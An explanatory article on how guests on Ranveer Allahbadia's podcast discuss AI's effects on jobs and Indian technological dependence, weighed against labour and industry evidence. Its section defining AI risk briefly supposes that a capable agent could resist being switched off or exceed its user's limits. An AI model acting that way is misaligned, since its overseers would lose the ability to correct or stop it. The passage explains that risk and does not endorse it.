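# Ranveer Allahbadia's podcast conversations on AI's future and dangers

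## Ranveer Allahbadia and The Ranveer Show

Ranveer Allahbadia is an Indian YouTuber, podcaster and businessman from Mumbai, known online as BeerBiceps, the name of his first YouTube channel. Since about 2019 he has hosted The Ranveer Show (TRS), a podcast of long interviews with separate English and Hindi series. His guests have included film stars, cricketers, politicians, monks and army veterans. Some guests, including the author Rajiv Malhotra, the entrepreneur Varun Mayya and the AI teacher Ansh Mehra, have told his very large Indian audience how they expect artificial intelligence to affect jobs and the country.

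### From fitness videos to long interviews

Allahbadia came to interviewing indirectly. In his own account, BeerBiceps' *Ranveer Allahbadia*, he grew up in a family of doctors, did not want to follow them, and studied engineering as the next best option. After his degree, he set out to launch a fitness app. He was advised to promote himself with content, so he started the BeerBiceps channel in 2015, at first with fitness and cooking videos and later with self-development and styling. A year or two later, he met up again with Viraj, a junior from his college, who became his manager. They noticed that new influencers and advertisers had trouble finding each other, and founded a talent agency, Monk Entertainment, in the basement of Allahbadia's building. It grew from three or four young engineers to more than 200 people. Forbes Asia put him on its "30 Under 30" list in 2022 for the agency, not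 the podcast.

The podcast's first guests were other YouTubers and some Bollywood celebrities. In BeerBiceps' *Raw Convesation With Manish Pandey*, the write-up of the 200th episode, Allahbadia recalls that during the pandemic lockdown he picked up a colleague each morning, set up the equipment at his own place, and drove the colleague home before the evening curfew. The show also moved to Zoom calls, and its guests in that period came from defence, history and spirituality as well as film. Pandey, his mentor and business partner, says the team had expected educational talk to get modest views. By February 2023 the team had recorded more than 200 episodes in English and more than 100 in Hindi.

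### Two series, two sets of numbers

The English and Hindi series number their episodes separately, so an episode number is of little use without the name of the series. English no. 493 is a May 2025 conversation with Kavya Karnatac, who makes on-the-ground documentaries, according to the notes to The Ranveer Show's *KK Create X BeerBiceps Podcast*. The Hindi series reached no. 493 about a year later. The language labels are also inexact, since the Hindi series has English notes and titles that mix the two languages.

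The Ranveer Show published its 500th English episode on 6 June 2025. Rephonic lists the guest as Maa Gyan Suveera, a tantra teacher who had been on the show before. An episode titled "900 Podcasts Later..." followed twelve days later, and that total presumably counts episodes in both languages.

After that, the English series slowed from about two episodes a week in the spring of 2025 to about one, taking nineteen weeks to go from no. 500 to no. 519. In PodcastAI's listing, *BeerBiceps aka Ranveer Allahbadia*, the last five of these are documentaries and vlogs of roughly half an hour, on subjects such as the Punjab floods, a festival in Kolkata and a day in the host's life. The Hindi series kept to long interviews and a faster pace, going from no. 487 to no. 509 between 5 April and 3 June 2026, or two to three episodes a week.

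### How an episode works

Most interviews last between one and two hours. An April 2026 interview with the cricketer Kevin Pietersen lasted 42 minutes, while an August 2023 introduction to astrology with the spiritual writer Rajarshi Nandy lasted two hours and 23 minutes.

The Ranveer Show has a wide range of guests. In the sixteen days up to its *Kevin Pietersen X BeerBiceps* (2026), the Hindi series released eight episodes. A historian talked about an eighteenth-century Maratha commander, and a former journalist talked about Pakistan's intelligence service. The geopolitical commentator Abhijit Chavda explained why Iran and the United States are enemies, and another guest taught the home worship of the deity Bhairav. Ansh Mehra's episode on AI tools and income came two days after an episode with a cricketer and two days before one with a Jain monk. A regular listener would have heard AI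 discussed as one of many subjects, at the same length and in much the same tone as war, money, God and sport.

Allahbadia asks his questions as a curious beginner, and his conversations tend to range widely. The timed topics in his episode notes include "Pakistan History 101" and "Tamil Nadu politics 101". His August 2024 interview with S. Somanath, then chairman of the Indian space agency ISRO, is typical. According to the episode notes reproduced in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Ranveer Show*, it begins with India's Moon landing, then covers Mars colonies, aliens (about eight minutes), the spiritual side of being a scientist, AI and robotics (about nine minutes), war in space, China, and how to get a job at ISRO. He asked a brain surgeon, Alok Sharma, about tumours and stem cells, and also about the sixth sense.

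Critics have complained that Allahbadia oversimplifies. He responded in a 2024 interview with Smita Prakash, ANI's *SHOCKING Truth About Influencers, Podcasting Future & Brand Building*, saying that he wants his material to be relatable and easy to understand. That approach is useful for someone who has never had a language model explained to them. The show's format is a bigger weakness than its simple questions. Usually one guest talks for an hour or more with no second expert in the room, so an overstated claim stands unless Allahbadia catches it himself. He says interviews with film stars have further limits, because the stars are available only around a release, their managers rule out some topics, and time is short. Those limits matter less for technologists and authors, who can generally talk about whatever they like.

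The published notes need careful reading. They follow a template: a block of links, a paragraph of praise for the guest, a list of subjects, a line recommending the episode as "a valuable resource", and then the timed topics. A topic such as "Coding is Dead, Programming is Life" shows that the subject came up, but only the recording can show what the guest argued and whether Allahbadia pressed him on it. The times can also be wrong. The topics for the episode on Pakistani intelligence run to almost two hours, but the audio edition lasts an hour and 47 minutes.

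### The businesses in the notes

Most of the notes advertise Allahbadia's own companies before they introduce the guest. In August 2023 the usual link was to Level SuperMind, which he called his meditation app and later his "mind performance" app. By August 2024 the notes also promoted a podcasting course from BeerBiceps SkillHouse, a business he co-founded that, according to BeerBiceps, sells courses in content creation, video editing and digital branding. The episode list in BeerBiceps' *The Ranveer Show हिंदी* shows that by the spring of 2026 the SkillHouse link had moved to the top of most notes, with the app a line or two below. Some notes also carry outside advertising, such as a promotion for the business software company Odoo in an episode on cricket and a film trailer in an interview with the film's star, Manoj Bajpayee.

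This is relevant to the AI episodes because people who worry that AI will take their work are also likely customers for a course in new skills. Mehra's interview is presented as help with careers and with "avoiding job displacement", and its notes open with the link to SkillHouse. Nothing in the notes suggests that the advertising shaped what Mehra or Allahbadia said, but the show has a commercial reason to prefer advice to learn something new quickly over answers that leave the listener with nothing to buy.

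### An award and a ban

On 8 March 2024, Prime Minister Narendra Modi gave Allahbadia the "Disruptor of the Year" prize at the government's first National Creators Award in New Delhi. Exchange4media's *National Creators Award* (2024) reported that the prize was for the podcast.

Less than a year later, a court took the show off the air. Allahbadia had made a sexually explicit remark on *India's Got Latent*, an online comedy programme, which led to complaints and several police cases. On 18 February 2025 the Supreme Court temporarily protected him from arrest but barred him and his associates from airing any show on YouTube or elsewhere. He replied that the podcast was his only livelihood and that about 280 employees depended on it. On 3 March the judges let him resume, according to The Week's *India's Got Latent row SC allows podcaster Allahbadia to resume* (2025). The order of the Supreme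 Court of India (2025) set two conditions: he had to undertake that the show would meet standards of decency that made it suitable for viewers of any age, and no episode could touch on the merits of the pending cases. By mid-April the English series was back to about two episodes a week. The police cases remained open until the court quashed them in 2026, as Bar and Bench's *India's Got Latent row* reported.

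### What "AI" and "AI risk" mean

Most current talk of AI, on the show and elsewhere, is about *large language models*, which are AI systems that developers train on large amounts of text to produce and work with language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. In the first and longest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Further training rewards useful answers and solved problems. Developers don't write the model's knowledge or habits in by hand, so they can find its behaviour hard to predict.

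An *AI agent* is an AI system, now usually a language model with software tools attached, that carries out a multi-step task by itself instead of only answering questions. After a person sets the goal, the agent takes a first step, such as searching the web or running code, and uses the result to choose the next, continuing until it finishes or gets stuck. A reader may notice a chatbot's mistake, but an agent with access to a company's email or bank account can act on its own mistake before anyone has checked. Mehra's episode explicitly distinguishes tools from agents, and one of its timed topics introduces the agent as a "drunk intern".

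"AI risk" is a vaguer phrase, and people use it for at least four dangers that have different causes.

*Loss of work* is the danger that employers use AI for tasks they now pay people to do. It grows as the systems work better. Firms can cause this loss through mass dismissals or, less visibly, by no longer hiring graduates. The show gives a lot of career and money advice, so the subject is easy to bring up, and it appears in episodes that are mainly about something else. Hindi episode no. 508, with the financial educator Sanjay Kathuria, has a segment of about three and a half minutes on why job losses are "inevitable", between segments on the middle class and the mindset of the rich. Another guest, the investor Basesh Gala, offers predictions about the outsourcing company TCS "in the age of AI".

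*Misuse* is when someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, and the system does what they want. For example, a fraudster clones a relative's voice to ask for money, a political operative circulates a deepfake (a fabricated picture, recording or video of a real person), or a hacker uses a model to look for security flaws in a bank's software. Policing and models that refuse such requests both help.

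*Technological dependence* threatens countries more than individuals. It arises when a country relies on AI, data services and chips that foreign companies or governments control. Whoever controls them can raise prices, cut off supply, collect data or influence what millions of people read, so the worry about dependence is also a worry about concentrated power. The usual proposal is *sovereign AI*, meaning models and computing capacity that a country builds and controls itself. The notes to Mehra's episode list two Indian efforts, Sarvam and BharatGen. Such independence is a matter of degree, since a model that Indian engineers train in India may still run on imported chips.

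*Loss of control* is the danger that advanced AI systems act against human intentions and that people cannot correct or stop them. This can happen without anyone intending harm. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, and the system may learn to pursue something other than what they had in mind. The difference may be a nuisance in a chatbot but could be much worse in a capable agent, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because that would stop it from achieving almost any goal. Researchers disagree about how likely the extreme versions are, in which humanity permanently loses its say over the future. Milder forms, such as an agent exceeding the limits its user set, can occur without anything so extreme.

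A speaker can be alarmed about one of these dangers and relaxed about the others, and the remedies sometimes conflict. Sovereign AI would do little about loss of control, since a model from Bengaluru can go wrong in the same way as one from San Francisco. It may even increase the risk if a government cuts testing short to catch up with foreign laboratories. Holding back automation to protect jobs could leave a country's own AI companies with fewer customers at home and make the country more dependent on foreign AI.

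## Rajiv Malhotra on AI, national power and India's dependence

Rajiv Malhotra, an Indian-American author and activist, said on The Ranveer Show that AI could help turn countries like India into colonies again. The show's write-up, BeerBiceps' *A Cyber World War Is Coming*, generously introduces him as a "renowned computer scientist" who has spent fifty years in the United States studying AI, among other subjects. According to the guest biography in TNT Radio's *Rajiv Malhotra on Deprogram with Michael Parker* (2022), he trained as a physicist, specialised in AI as a computer scientist in the 1970s, and then had a corporate career and founded several IT companies. Since the early 1990s he has studied civilisations through his non-profit Infinity Foundation in Princeton. He told Abhivardhan and Bhattacharyya, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power*, that AI was a very basic field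 when he studied it, and that he then set it aside and returned to it only about five years before his 2021 book.

The Wire lists Malhotra among the right-wing influencers with whom Allahbadia has collaborated, but Malhotra also criticises the Indian right over AI. In a video interview for Manushi, he faults the ruling party, the RSS (the Hindu nationalist organisation close to it), and India's spiritual leaders and scientists for failing to meet the challenge of AI. He compares the country's elite to the captains and passengers of the Titanic.

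### Dating the episode

The write-up has no date or episode number. It welcomes Malhotra back, so he had appeared at least once before, and it promotes *Snakes in the Ganga* as his recent book. Two other websites reposted the episode "Explosive Geopolitics Truths With Rajiv M", no. 288 in the English series, and both link to the write-up, so "Rajiv M" is almost certainly Malhotra. No. 288 is probably this same conversation under its YouTube title, although a repost could also link to an earlier interview with the same guest.

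If the interview is the same one, it dates from about March 2023, since My Podcast Data lists episode 306 under 19 May 2023 and the series was then publishing about two episodes a week. That would place the interview a few months after the release of ChatGPT and two years after Malhotra's book on AI.

### What he argued on the show

The write-up gives Malhotra's views as short first-person quotations, evidently condensed from a much longer talk. He first says that AI would wipe out many jobs. He then says that whichever country wins in AI will conquer the others, take over their economies and make their people slaves. He sees the United States and China as the two competitors, thinks China may win, and predicts that this colonisation "will start by 2030".

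Malhotra compares AI to the industrial revolution. Britain mechanised its factories first and could outcompete any other manufacturing society, and Indians became labour and a market for British goods. This time, he says, rich and powerful men will control the AI and the robots, and companies like Google will be the new East India Company, the private trading firm that came to rule much of India. China protected itself by denying such companies power and building its own social media platforms.

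Malhotra attributes the contest between the United States and China largely to American carelessness. He says China used American money to turn against America, learned the technology from Apple, and is now building competitors. He also says China believes the United States depends on it too heavily to put on the brakes. Malhotra disagrees with Donald Trump on many policies but credits him with calling China's bluff. He thinks India has some leverage because it sits on important sea routes and is "kind of in the way of China".

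Malhotra's advice is mostly that Indians should build their own platforms and technology giants and keep them instead of selling them to Americans. He says industrialists should pay the IITs, India's elite public engineering institutes, to create such companies. He would also like the next prime minister to be younger and have good technical knowledge.

The episode has "cyber world war" in its title, but the write-up has very little about cyberattacks. The war Malhotra describes is economic, and his 2030 date is hard to test. He had already described colonisation in 2021, if the word means that foreign companies run much of India's digital life. If it means conquest and slavery, the write-up does not explain how that would happen beyond the comparison with Britain. That comparison is weakest here because the East India Company had soldiers and collected taxes, while Malhotra concedes in his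 book that today's technology companies will not wield military power, "at least not directly".

### The book and its five battlegrounds

Malhotra makes the argument more fully in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power: 5 Battlegrounds*, which Rupa published in January 2021. According to the press report *India has disappointing level of AI development*, he argues that AI upsets five already unstable balances, and that a period of chaos will follow before a new balance forms.

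The first battleground is economic development and jobs, where he expects AI to concentrate wealth and possibly cause unprecedented unemployment. The second is world power, where the United States and China pull ahead of other states and some private companies may become stronger than many governments. The third is psychological control, in which platforms learn what people want, feed it to them and gradually take over their choices. He calls this the "moronization of the masses". The fourth is the self, where he objects to treating a human being as a biological machine whose emotions a company can predict and then supply artificially. The fifth is India, because all the other battles are being fought there. He considers the country especially vulnerable because of its overpopulation, unemployment, poor education and reliance on imported technology.

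Malhotra uses "AI" for a group of technologies that includes semiconductors, robotics, quantum computing and 5G. This makes his book easier to read but its claims less precise, since a country can be strong in one of these technologies and have almost nothing in another.

Several steps of Malhotra's argument, most importantly one about data, appear in the book and in other interviews but not in the show's write-up. In *Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence & Law and Rajiv Malhotra discuss the role of AI*, he compares data to a medicinal plant. When a drug company isolates a molecule from a plant that an Amazonian community has long used, the community can claim a share of the profits. He says India's data, drawn from an unusually wide range of languages, genes and incomes, is likewise raw material for foreign algorithms, and he asks why India gives it away. He cites the Kumbh Mela, a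 vast Hindu pilgrimage, and says Yogi Adityanath, the chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, made a serious blunder by letting foreigners study it when Indian universities could have bid for the work.

Malhotra makes a similar complaint about labour, saying that India trains many AI workers but they do low-level work or create intellectual property for foreign owners. He also says that developers train their systems on Western studies of India, so the systems treat European experience as normal for everybody. On the show, he applied that last complaint to universities and to Indian students who go abroad to study their own history.

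He has repeated his main argument elsewhere. The Infinity Foundation (2022) summarised an interview with the futurist Peter J. Scott in which Malhotra again compared the leading AI companies to the East India Company. A later Infinity Foundation newsletter describes a talk on China's use of AI in weapons and in wartime propaganda against India. The title of another interview, Bharatvaarta's *India Is Losing the AI War*, reflects his view of the country's failure to build its own platforms.

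### Objections from two engineers

The most useful criticism came from a fairly friendly panel on the book, summarised in Banerjea's *Tech Leaders Discussion on Rajiv Malhotra's AI Book*. M. Vidyasagar, a former director of the Indian defence ministry's AI and robotics centre, did not think foreigners could lock India out of AI, because anyone can use the open-source tools for building it. He wanted the government to provide networks and interfaces in every Indian language and otherwise stay out of the way, partly because he feared a surveillance state. Shailesh Kumar, chief data scientist at the telecoms company Jio, objected to the pessimism about jobs. He said that ride-hailing apps help drivers find passengers, and that Jio was helping small neighbourhood grocers manage their stock and prices instead of cutting them out.

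Malhotra replied that the tools are open only in theory. IBM's Watson was not open source, and Microsoft had obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. The big platforms also had years of data that no newcomer could match. He expected foreign companies to stay "in the driver's seat" and charge Indians to use their technology.

Kumar then came to agree with much of this view. He called open source a façade, because a company gives away only what its competitors can't do much with. He described AI as the top of a stack, with chips at the bottom and computers, software and data in between. Foreign companies supplied every layer, and any of them could cut India off.

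Vidyasagar was more right about software than Malhotra allowed. Anyone can download models far better than GPT-3 from Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Kumar's point about the lower layers has held up better, as India's own efforts show.

### Was India ten years behind?

Malhotra uses the figure loosely. In the book, he says India is at least a decade behind China. In the interview with Abhivardhan and Bhattacharyya, he says it is about ten years behind both China and the United States, and later "10, 15 years". He doesn't say what he is measuring. If Indian engineers had literally been ten years behind in 2021, they would have been working at the level of 2011, before the breakthroughs in neural networks that current AI is built on, and they plainly were not. The claim is more persuasive if it is about ownership, because no Indian company was competing with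 Google or OpenAI.

India is now clearly less than a decade behind in the models themselves. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam, a Bengaluru startup, to build a sovereign language model. Its release the following month still used a Mistral model as its base, but in February 2026 it presented two models that it had trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters, or internal numbers. Nobody had a comparable system in 2016. The best American and Chinese models are much stronger, though, and India has no company at that level.

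The gap in computing is wider. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, has a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. By late 2025 it offered researchers and startups subsidised use of roughly 38,000 AI processors. This is close to the public investment Malhotra wanted when he asked the panel for an AI equivalent of India's atomic research centre. But xAI, a single American company, already had about 200,000 processors at one site in Memphis by early 2025.

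Foreign companies also design the AI processors India uses and make them abroad. The large chip factory that the government approved for the Tata group in 2024 will use manufacturing processes several generations too old for advanced AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many such chips India and most other countries could buy. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply, but the episode showed that Kumar's worry about suppliers was realistic. In October 2025 Google and the parent company of Jio, Kumar's employer at the time of the panel, began offering eligible Jio customers eighteen months of a paid Gemini plan for free. The offer is good value for a student, but it closely resembles the bargain Malhotra warned about, in which Indians get a free service and a foreign company gets the users.

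So "ten years" was a poor measurement of a real dependence.

### Would the least educated suffer most?

Malhotra argues in the book that AI could be shattering for countries like India because so many people lack the education to adapt. At the panel he said that "the Amazons of the world" would disrupt the bottom 500 million, such as street vendors and local shopkeepers. He added that the industrial revolution moved workers from farm to factory over generations, while AI will disrupt people in mid-career, and that a new balance might take 25 to 50 years to reach.

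The evidence on which jobs AI can do suggests the opposite. The International Labour Organization's 2025 index of exposure to generative AI ranked clerical work highest, and put about 34 percent of jobs in rich countries in exposed occupations, compared with 11 percent in low-income countries. Language models can draft letters and process claims, but they can't do manual work such as carrying bricks or frying samosas. Office workers with some education are therefore likely to be affected first.

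That doesn't fully answer Malhotra, because an index of tasks does not measure losses like those of his shopkeeper, who loses customers to a platform. Poorer workers also have less to live on while they retrain. He may still be right that they would recover worst from a large shock, though he was probably wrong that they would be hit first. More recently, an episode of Infinity Foundation's *Rajiv Malhotra's Podcast* discussed whether India's huge young population will be an advantage or a liability as AI advances.

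### Which dangers he raised

On the show, Malhotra focused on technological dependence and, to a much lesser extent, loss of work. He discusses deliberate misuse more in his other talks, where he warns that whoever holds the data could learn a community's "hot buttons" and set Indians against one another, as the British did. He also mentions research on viruses that would attack only people with particular DNA.

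The write-up does not mention loss of control. Malhotra came closest to the subject in the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence & Law interview, when he discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He thought AGI was nearer than many believed and would arrive gradually, but he was more concerned about practical, near-term systems that companies were closing off. He also recognized that a learning system can be too complex for anyone to explain its decisions, and treated this as a legal question of who is liable when an algorithm chooses wrongly. In his account, somebody always controls the AI, usually an American or Chinese company. He wants Indians to have that control, and gives little thought to whether they would be able to control it.

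## Varun Mayya and Ansh Mehra on AI and work

Malhotra discusses jobs mainly as part of a contest between countries. Varun Mayya and Ansh Mehra, who both teach Indians about AI online, start with individual workers, who want to know which skills will still pay.

### Varun Mayya on other podcasts

Mayya founded the company Avalon Labs and makes videos about AI. In February 2026 he moderated a talk in Bengaluru between Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Govindan Rangarajan, the director of the Indian Institute of Science (IISc). No episode of The Ranveer Show with Mayya can be confirmed, so his views here come from other podcasts.

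In Chartable's description of an undated interview, *SCARY Future with AI and How to Save our Jobs*, the host warns that the episode might frighten listeners and calls Mayya "bullish about AI". They discuss how AI is taking over jobs, which skills will matter, and how to join the "top 1%" in one's job. Aiming for the top 1% is reasonable advice for one ambitious person, but it can't work for a whole workforce.

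*Varun Mayya On India Vs America, AI Creators, Job Loss*, an episode of the founders' podcast The Neon Show, covers job losses and whether India will ever produce an Apple or a Microsoft. Malhotra asks a similar question, but the hosts present Mayya's conversation as a case for celebrating capitalism in India, which suggests that he looks to founders more than to the state. In *How AI and Deepfakes are changing Content Creation for Modern Businesses*, an episode of The BarberShop with Shantanu, Mayya discusses using AI avatars and deepfakes to build a personal brand, though fraudsters use the same technique to impersonate people.

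### Ansh Mehra's episode

Mehra's interview with Allahbadia, episode 483 of the Hindi series, was published on 27 March 2026 and runs for an hour and 25 minutes. Its title includes a Hindi instruction to multiply one's income with AI tools and agents, and describes Mehra as "India's Top A.I. Coach".

The notes from The Ranveer Show list eighteen timed topics. The longest, at about ten and a half minutes, is a live demonstration of a "roadmap" to a high-paying job. The next longest, at nine minutes, is on how not to build a "stupid" AI startup. Shorter segments cover graphic design, cinema, "digital immortality" and getting chatbots to mention a business in their answers, which marketers call generative engine optimisation.

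Three minutes of the conversation are about "India's 1 Lakh Crore AI Revolution". One lakh crore is a trillion rupees, roughly ten times the budget of the government's AI mission. The figure matches the size of a national research and innovation fund that the government launched in November 2025, but that fund pays for many technologies besides AI.

Mehra distinguishes AI tools from AI agents. In a job search, someone using a tool asks for a covering letter, reads it and decides whether to send it. An agent might search the listings, rewrite the CV for each employer and send the applications.

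The notes contain only the phrase "drunk intern", without an explanation. It probably means that an agent is quick and willing and gets through a surprising amount of work, but sounds just as confident when it is wrong. A sensible manager would give such an intern narrow instructions and check the results.

The comparison is good advice on supervising AI but less useful for planning a career. As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still make mistakes no sober intern would make, but they have quickly become less clumsy, so their clumsiness is unreliable protection for anyone's job.

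### Is coding dead?

The episode's first proper topic is "Coding is Dead, Programming is Life". According to the notes, Mehra explains why "high-level programming is outlasting simple coding". Coding here presumably means writing instructions in a computer language, and programming means deciding what the software should do, dividing the problem into parts and judging whether the result works.

The first half of the slogan has held up well, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. People there still choose the projects and are responsible for the results, which gives some support to the second half. But an agent that completes a day's work has to divide up the problem and test its own solution, so AI is also taking over part of what Mehra calls programming. The slogan also doesn't address how many people are needed. If one programmer with agents can do the work of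 five coders, programming may survive while four people still need new jobs, unless customers order much more software.

### ACE, SHAPE and the second brain

Mehra offers two frameworks, ACE for "context engineering" and SHAPE for staying employable. The notes do not include what either acronym stands for. The episode covers ACE in less than two minutes and SHAPE in about two and a half, so listeners can have heard only an outline of each.

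Context engineering is a common term among people who build with language models. A model has no information about a user's company, customers or earlier failed attempts unless someone supplies it, so the user, or a program acting for the user, has to choose which documents, examples and rules to give the model. Too little context leads to generic answers, and too much can make the model miss the important part. Mehra also recommends building a "second brain", which usually means an organised store of one's own notes that an AI system can search.

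This is better advice than the lists of magic prompts that circulated in 2023. A Free Press Journal headline, *Prompting Isn’t The Most Valuable Skill Anymore*, reflects the same change. But context engineering could lose its value too, because developers are building agents that search a company's files for the context themselves.

### The skills he expects to last

Mehra spends nearly seven minutes on five human skills that AI "can't replace". The notes name three of them: judgment, taste and pattern finding.

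Pattern finding is a strange choice, because machine learning works by finding patterns in data. AI systems already detect patterns in medical scans and protein sequences that people miss. Mehra may have meant something narrower, such as noticing that one customer's complaint explains a problem with another customer.

Hassabis, who heads one of the leading AI laboratories, discussed taste in science at the Bengaluru talk a month before Mehra's episode. Mayya paraphrases this taste as a sense of which experiments are worth the time. In the transcript, IISc's *Fireside Chat*, Hassabis said people develop it by doing research and called it "a little bit mysterious". He thought machines would probably have to experiment actively to learn it, as graduate students do, and that whether they could "remains to be seen". He was less sure than Mehra that taste will stay human.

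The evidence on demand for human judgment is more encouraging, at least for now. The Free Press Journal reports that the consultancy PwC analysed more than a billion job listings for its 2026 AI Jobs Barometer and found that roles requiring human judgment alongside AI were growing twice as fast as other jobs and paid more. Listings only show what employers want, though, and a fast-growing category can still be small. The finding also doesn't show that a worker who takes a course in judgment will get one of these jobs.

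Getting the experience is even harder for young workers. Tuck School of Business' *The Builder's Advantage* argues that AI struggles with tacit knowledge, the practical understanding that people pick up through experience. New graduates have little of it and rely more on what they learned from books and lectures, so they are the most vulnerable. Hassabis's account of taste is consistent with this, since people learn taste by doing the work. Graduates who are told to rely on judgment need a first job where they can make some bad decisions, but employers may stop offering such jobs.

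American data suggest this has started. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to show a 13 percent relative fall in employment since late 2022 among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Rising interest rates and earlier overhiring may explain part of this, but the pattern fits Tuck's argument better than the hope that young people who know the new tools will replace older workers.

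### Intellectual obesity

Mehra warns about "intellectual obesity" in the middle of his career advice, and about the "lazy brain" trap an hour later. The first phrase was already in use. Oman Observer's *Rising above intellectual obesity* (2025) applies it to people who hoard information from social media and AI and pass it on unchecked to avoid seeming unintelligent. The notes don't include Mehra's definition, but he probably means something similar, taking in a great deal while exercising the mind very little.

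Research on students supports him fairly well. *User discretion is advised* (2025), an article in IIT Madras's magazine Shaastra, reports that teachers in 2023 kept asking Yizhou Fan, an education researcher at Peking University, whether AI would take their jobs. He set up a randomised experiment to test whether students could learn with AI alone. In the published study, Fan and his colleagues had 117 university students revise an essay with help from ChatGPT, a human expert or a set of writing tools, or with no extra help. The ChatGPT group improved their essays most but did not learn significantly more about the subject than the others. The researchers warned of "metacognitive laziness", in which students hand over the planning and checking of their own thinking.

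One short writing task can't show how years of AI use will affect the mind. But it does distinguish between producing better work and becoming better at the work, a distinction that an episode about income could easily have left out. The experts in Shaastra advise students to use AI as a sparring partner, which seems compatible with Mehra's advice.

### Hiring in Indian IT services

Career advice from an Indian AI teacher matters most to the millions of people in IT services and the engineering students who hope to join them. Phanish Puranam, a professor of strategy, writes in INSEAD Knowledge that the most vulnerable jobs are low-level, need little collaboration or physical presence, and are done the same way at every company. Much of Indian IT fits this description. Its firms grew large by dividing software testing, maintenance and support into standard tasks that someone in Pune could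 do for a client in Ohio.

Employment in the industry has weakened, but AI can't be the whole cause. TCS, Infosys and Wipro together lost almost 64,000 employees in the year to March 2024, before AI agents could do much useful work. They had hired heavily during the pandemic, and then clients in America and Europe cut their spending. Nasscom, the industry's association, estimated that Indian technology companies as a whole still added about 126,000 jobs in the following year.

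In July 2025 TCS announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, mostly in middle and senior grades. Its chief executive, K. Krithivasan, blamed a mismatch of skills and denied that AI had made the workers unnecessary. Between March and December 2025 TCS shrank by roughly 25,000 people, while the next four largest Indian firms together grew by about as many. All five could buy the same AI, so some of TCS's job losses must have had causes specific to TCS. Even so, the combined headcount of the five companies, which once added tens of thousands of people a year, had stopped growing.

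Puranam thinks companies have stopped hiring for some roles because they expect AI to catch up, even where it can't yet do all the work. This explains a hiring freeze better than it explains mass dismissals. A graduate can therefore miss out on a job because of AI before AI can do it, and skill with current tools won't change the employer's forecast.

Mehra is right, then, to tell listeners not to prepare for routine coding work. The evidence for the larger promise in the title is much weaker. A freelancer who learns to work twice as fast can earn more while clients still pay the old price, but clients soon learn that rivals can buy the same tools. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied a large online freelancing platform after ChatGPT's release and found that freelancers in the most affected occupations got fewer jobs and earned less. Those with excellent records were no better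 protected and may even have lost more. The study covers only the first months of a much weaker technology, and some people have certainly increased their income with AI since then. Still, its findings are a poor sign for a strategy of doing good work and adopting the tools quickly.

### Will new work replace the old?

Indian history supports the hopeful case. Indian bank unions fought the introduction of computers in the 1980s, but computing later became one of the country's largest sources of middle-class jobs, which few people at the time could have predicted. Puranam already sees new tasks in running AI systems, checking that they comply with the rules, and managing how people work with them. In Ranjan and Bindra's *AI Literacy and the Future of Work in India* (2026), a podcast from the think tank Carnegie India, the entrepreneur Jaspreet Bindra discusses whether people, organisations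 and policymakers are prepared for the change.

In Newslaundry's *AI's 'magical' future* (2026), the economist and journalist Vivek Kaul tells Manisha Pande that most technologies destroy jobs at first and create new ones later. He isn't reassured, because the new jobs don't go to the "same people who are losing their jobs". Most bank clerks of the 1980s did not become programmers. Total employment can recover fully even if a software tester laid off at 45 never earns as much again.

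Kaul also doubts that "reskilling" will work. It depends on an employer hiring the person afterwards, and on the skill staying valuable for longer than it took to learn. Prompt writing is a discouraging example, since it went from a profession of the future to a skill of declining value within about three years. New industries do appear, as the growth of Indian IT shows, but the next one may not appear in time, and AI may also do much of the new work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, whereas an AI system that learns most office tasks would leave displaced office workers with fewer other jobs to move to.

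Technology executives are split too. Fortune (2026) reports that Bill McDermott of the software company ServiceNow predicts unemployment above 30 percent within years. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, allows for "temporary job displacement" but says most people don't enjoy their jobs and could use AI to start a "mini business". His remedy resembles the title of Mehra's episode, and Perplexity is one of the tools Mehra recommends to students and founders. But a worker who has just lost a salary may be short of the customers and savings a small business needs.

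### Who sells the training

Mehra makes his living from AI. His episode notes link to the YouTube channel of Cutting Edge School, which describes itself as India's leading brand for learning AI and claims more than 800,000 followers on social media. An Ansh Mehra, apparently the same man, teaches eight-day online workshops for school pupils in grades 6 to 12 through GrowFast. The *AI Summer Camp for Students (Batch 5)* has 1,375 students at ₹10,000 each, marked down from ₹15,000, and the *AI Winter Camp for Students* has another 793. If everyone paid the listed price, the two batches brought in about ₹21.7 million before costs. The pupils learn AI tools, build apps, make art and receive a certificate from The Times of India.

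Allahbadia has a related interest through SkillHouse, whose courses teach creative work that AI is quickly changing. His episode with Mehra includes a segment on the future of agencies and graphic design.

The money doesn't make the advice wrong. Someone who teaches AI will know more about it than most people, and the warning about lazy brains does little to sell a course. Still, anyone who sells this training does best when people find AI frightening but think a course can protect them, and the episode presents the danger in roughly that way. Others in the debate also have something to sell. Bindra has written a guide to AI literacy, and Srinivas sells the tool. Among the pessimists, McDermott's company sells automation software, and the second part of Kaul's series on AI and jobs is only available to Newslaundry subscribers.

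### How serious, and who must act

Judging by his other interviews, Mayya thinks AI will change work drastically and is excited by it. Mehra treats job loss as a serious danger for people who don't adapt and an opportunity for those who do. They differ more in tone than in substance, since both expect routine office work to disappear and want people to adapt early. Neither the notes to Mehra's episode nor the descriptions of Mayya's interviews mention loss of control, although an agent that behaves like a drunk intern is relevant to that risk.

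Both put most of the burden on the worker. Mehra gives institutions a slightly larger role, spending about seven minutes on building an "AI lab" in an office and four on AI in schools, using the engineering institute IIIT Delhi as the example. Malhotra expected industrialists and the next prime minister to act. In Mehra's episode, the government appears mainly as a source of money for Indian AI.

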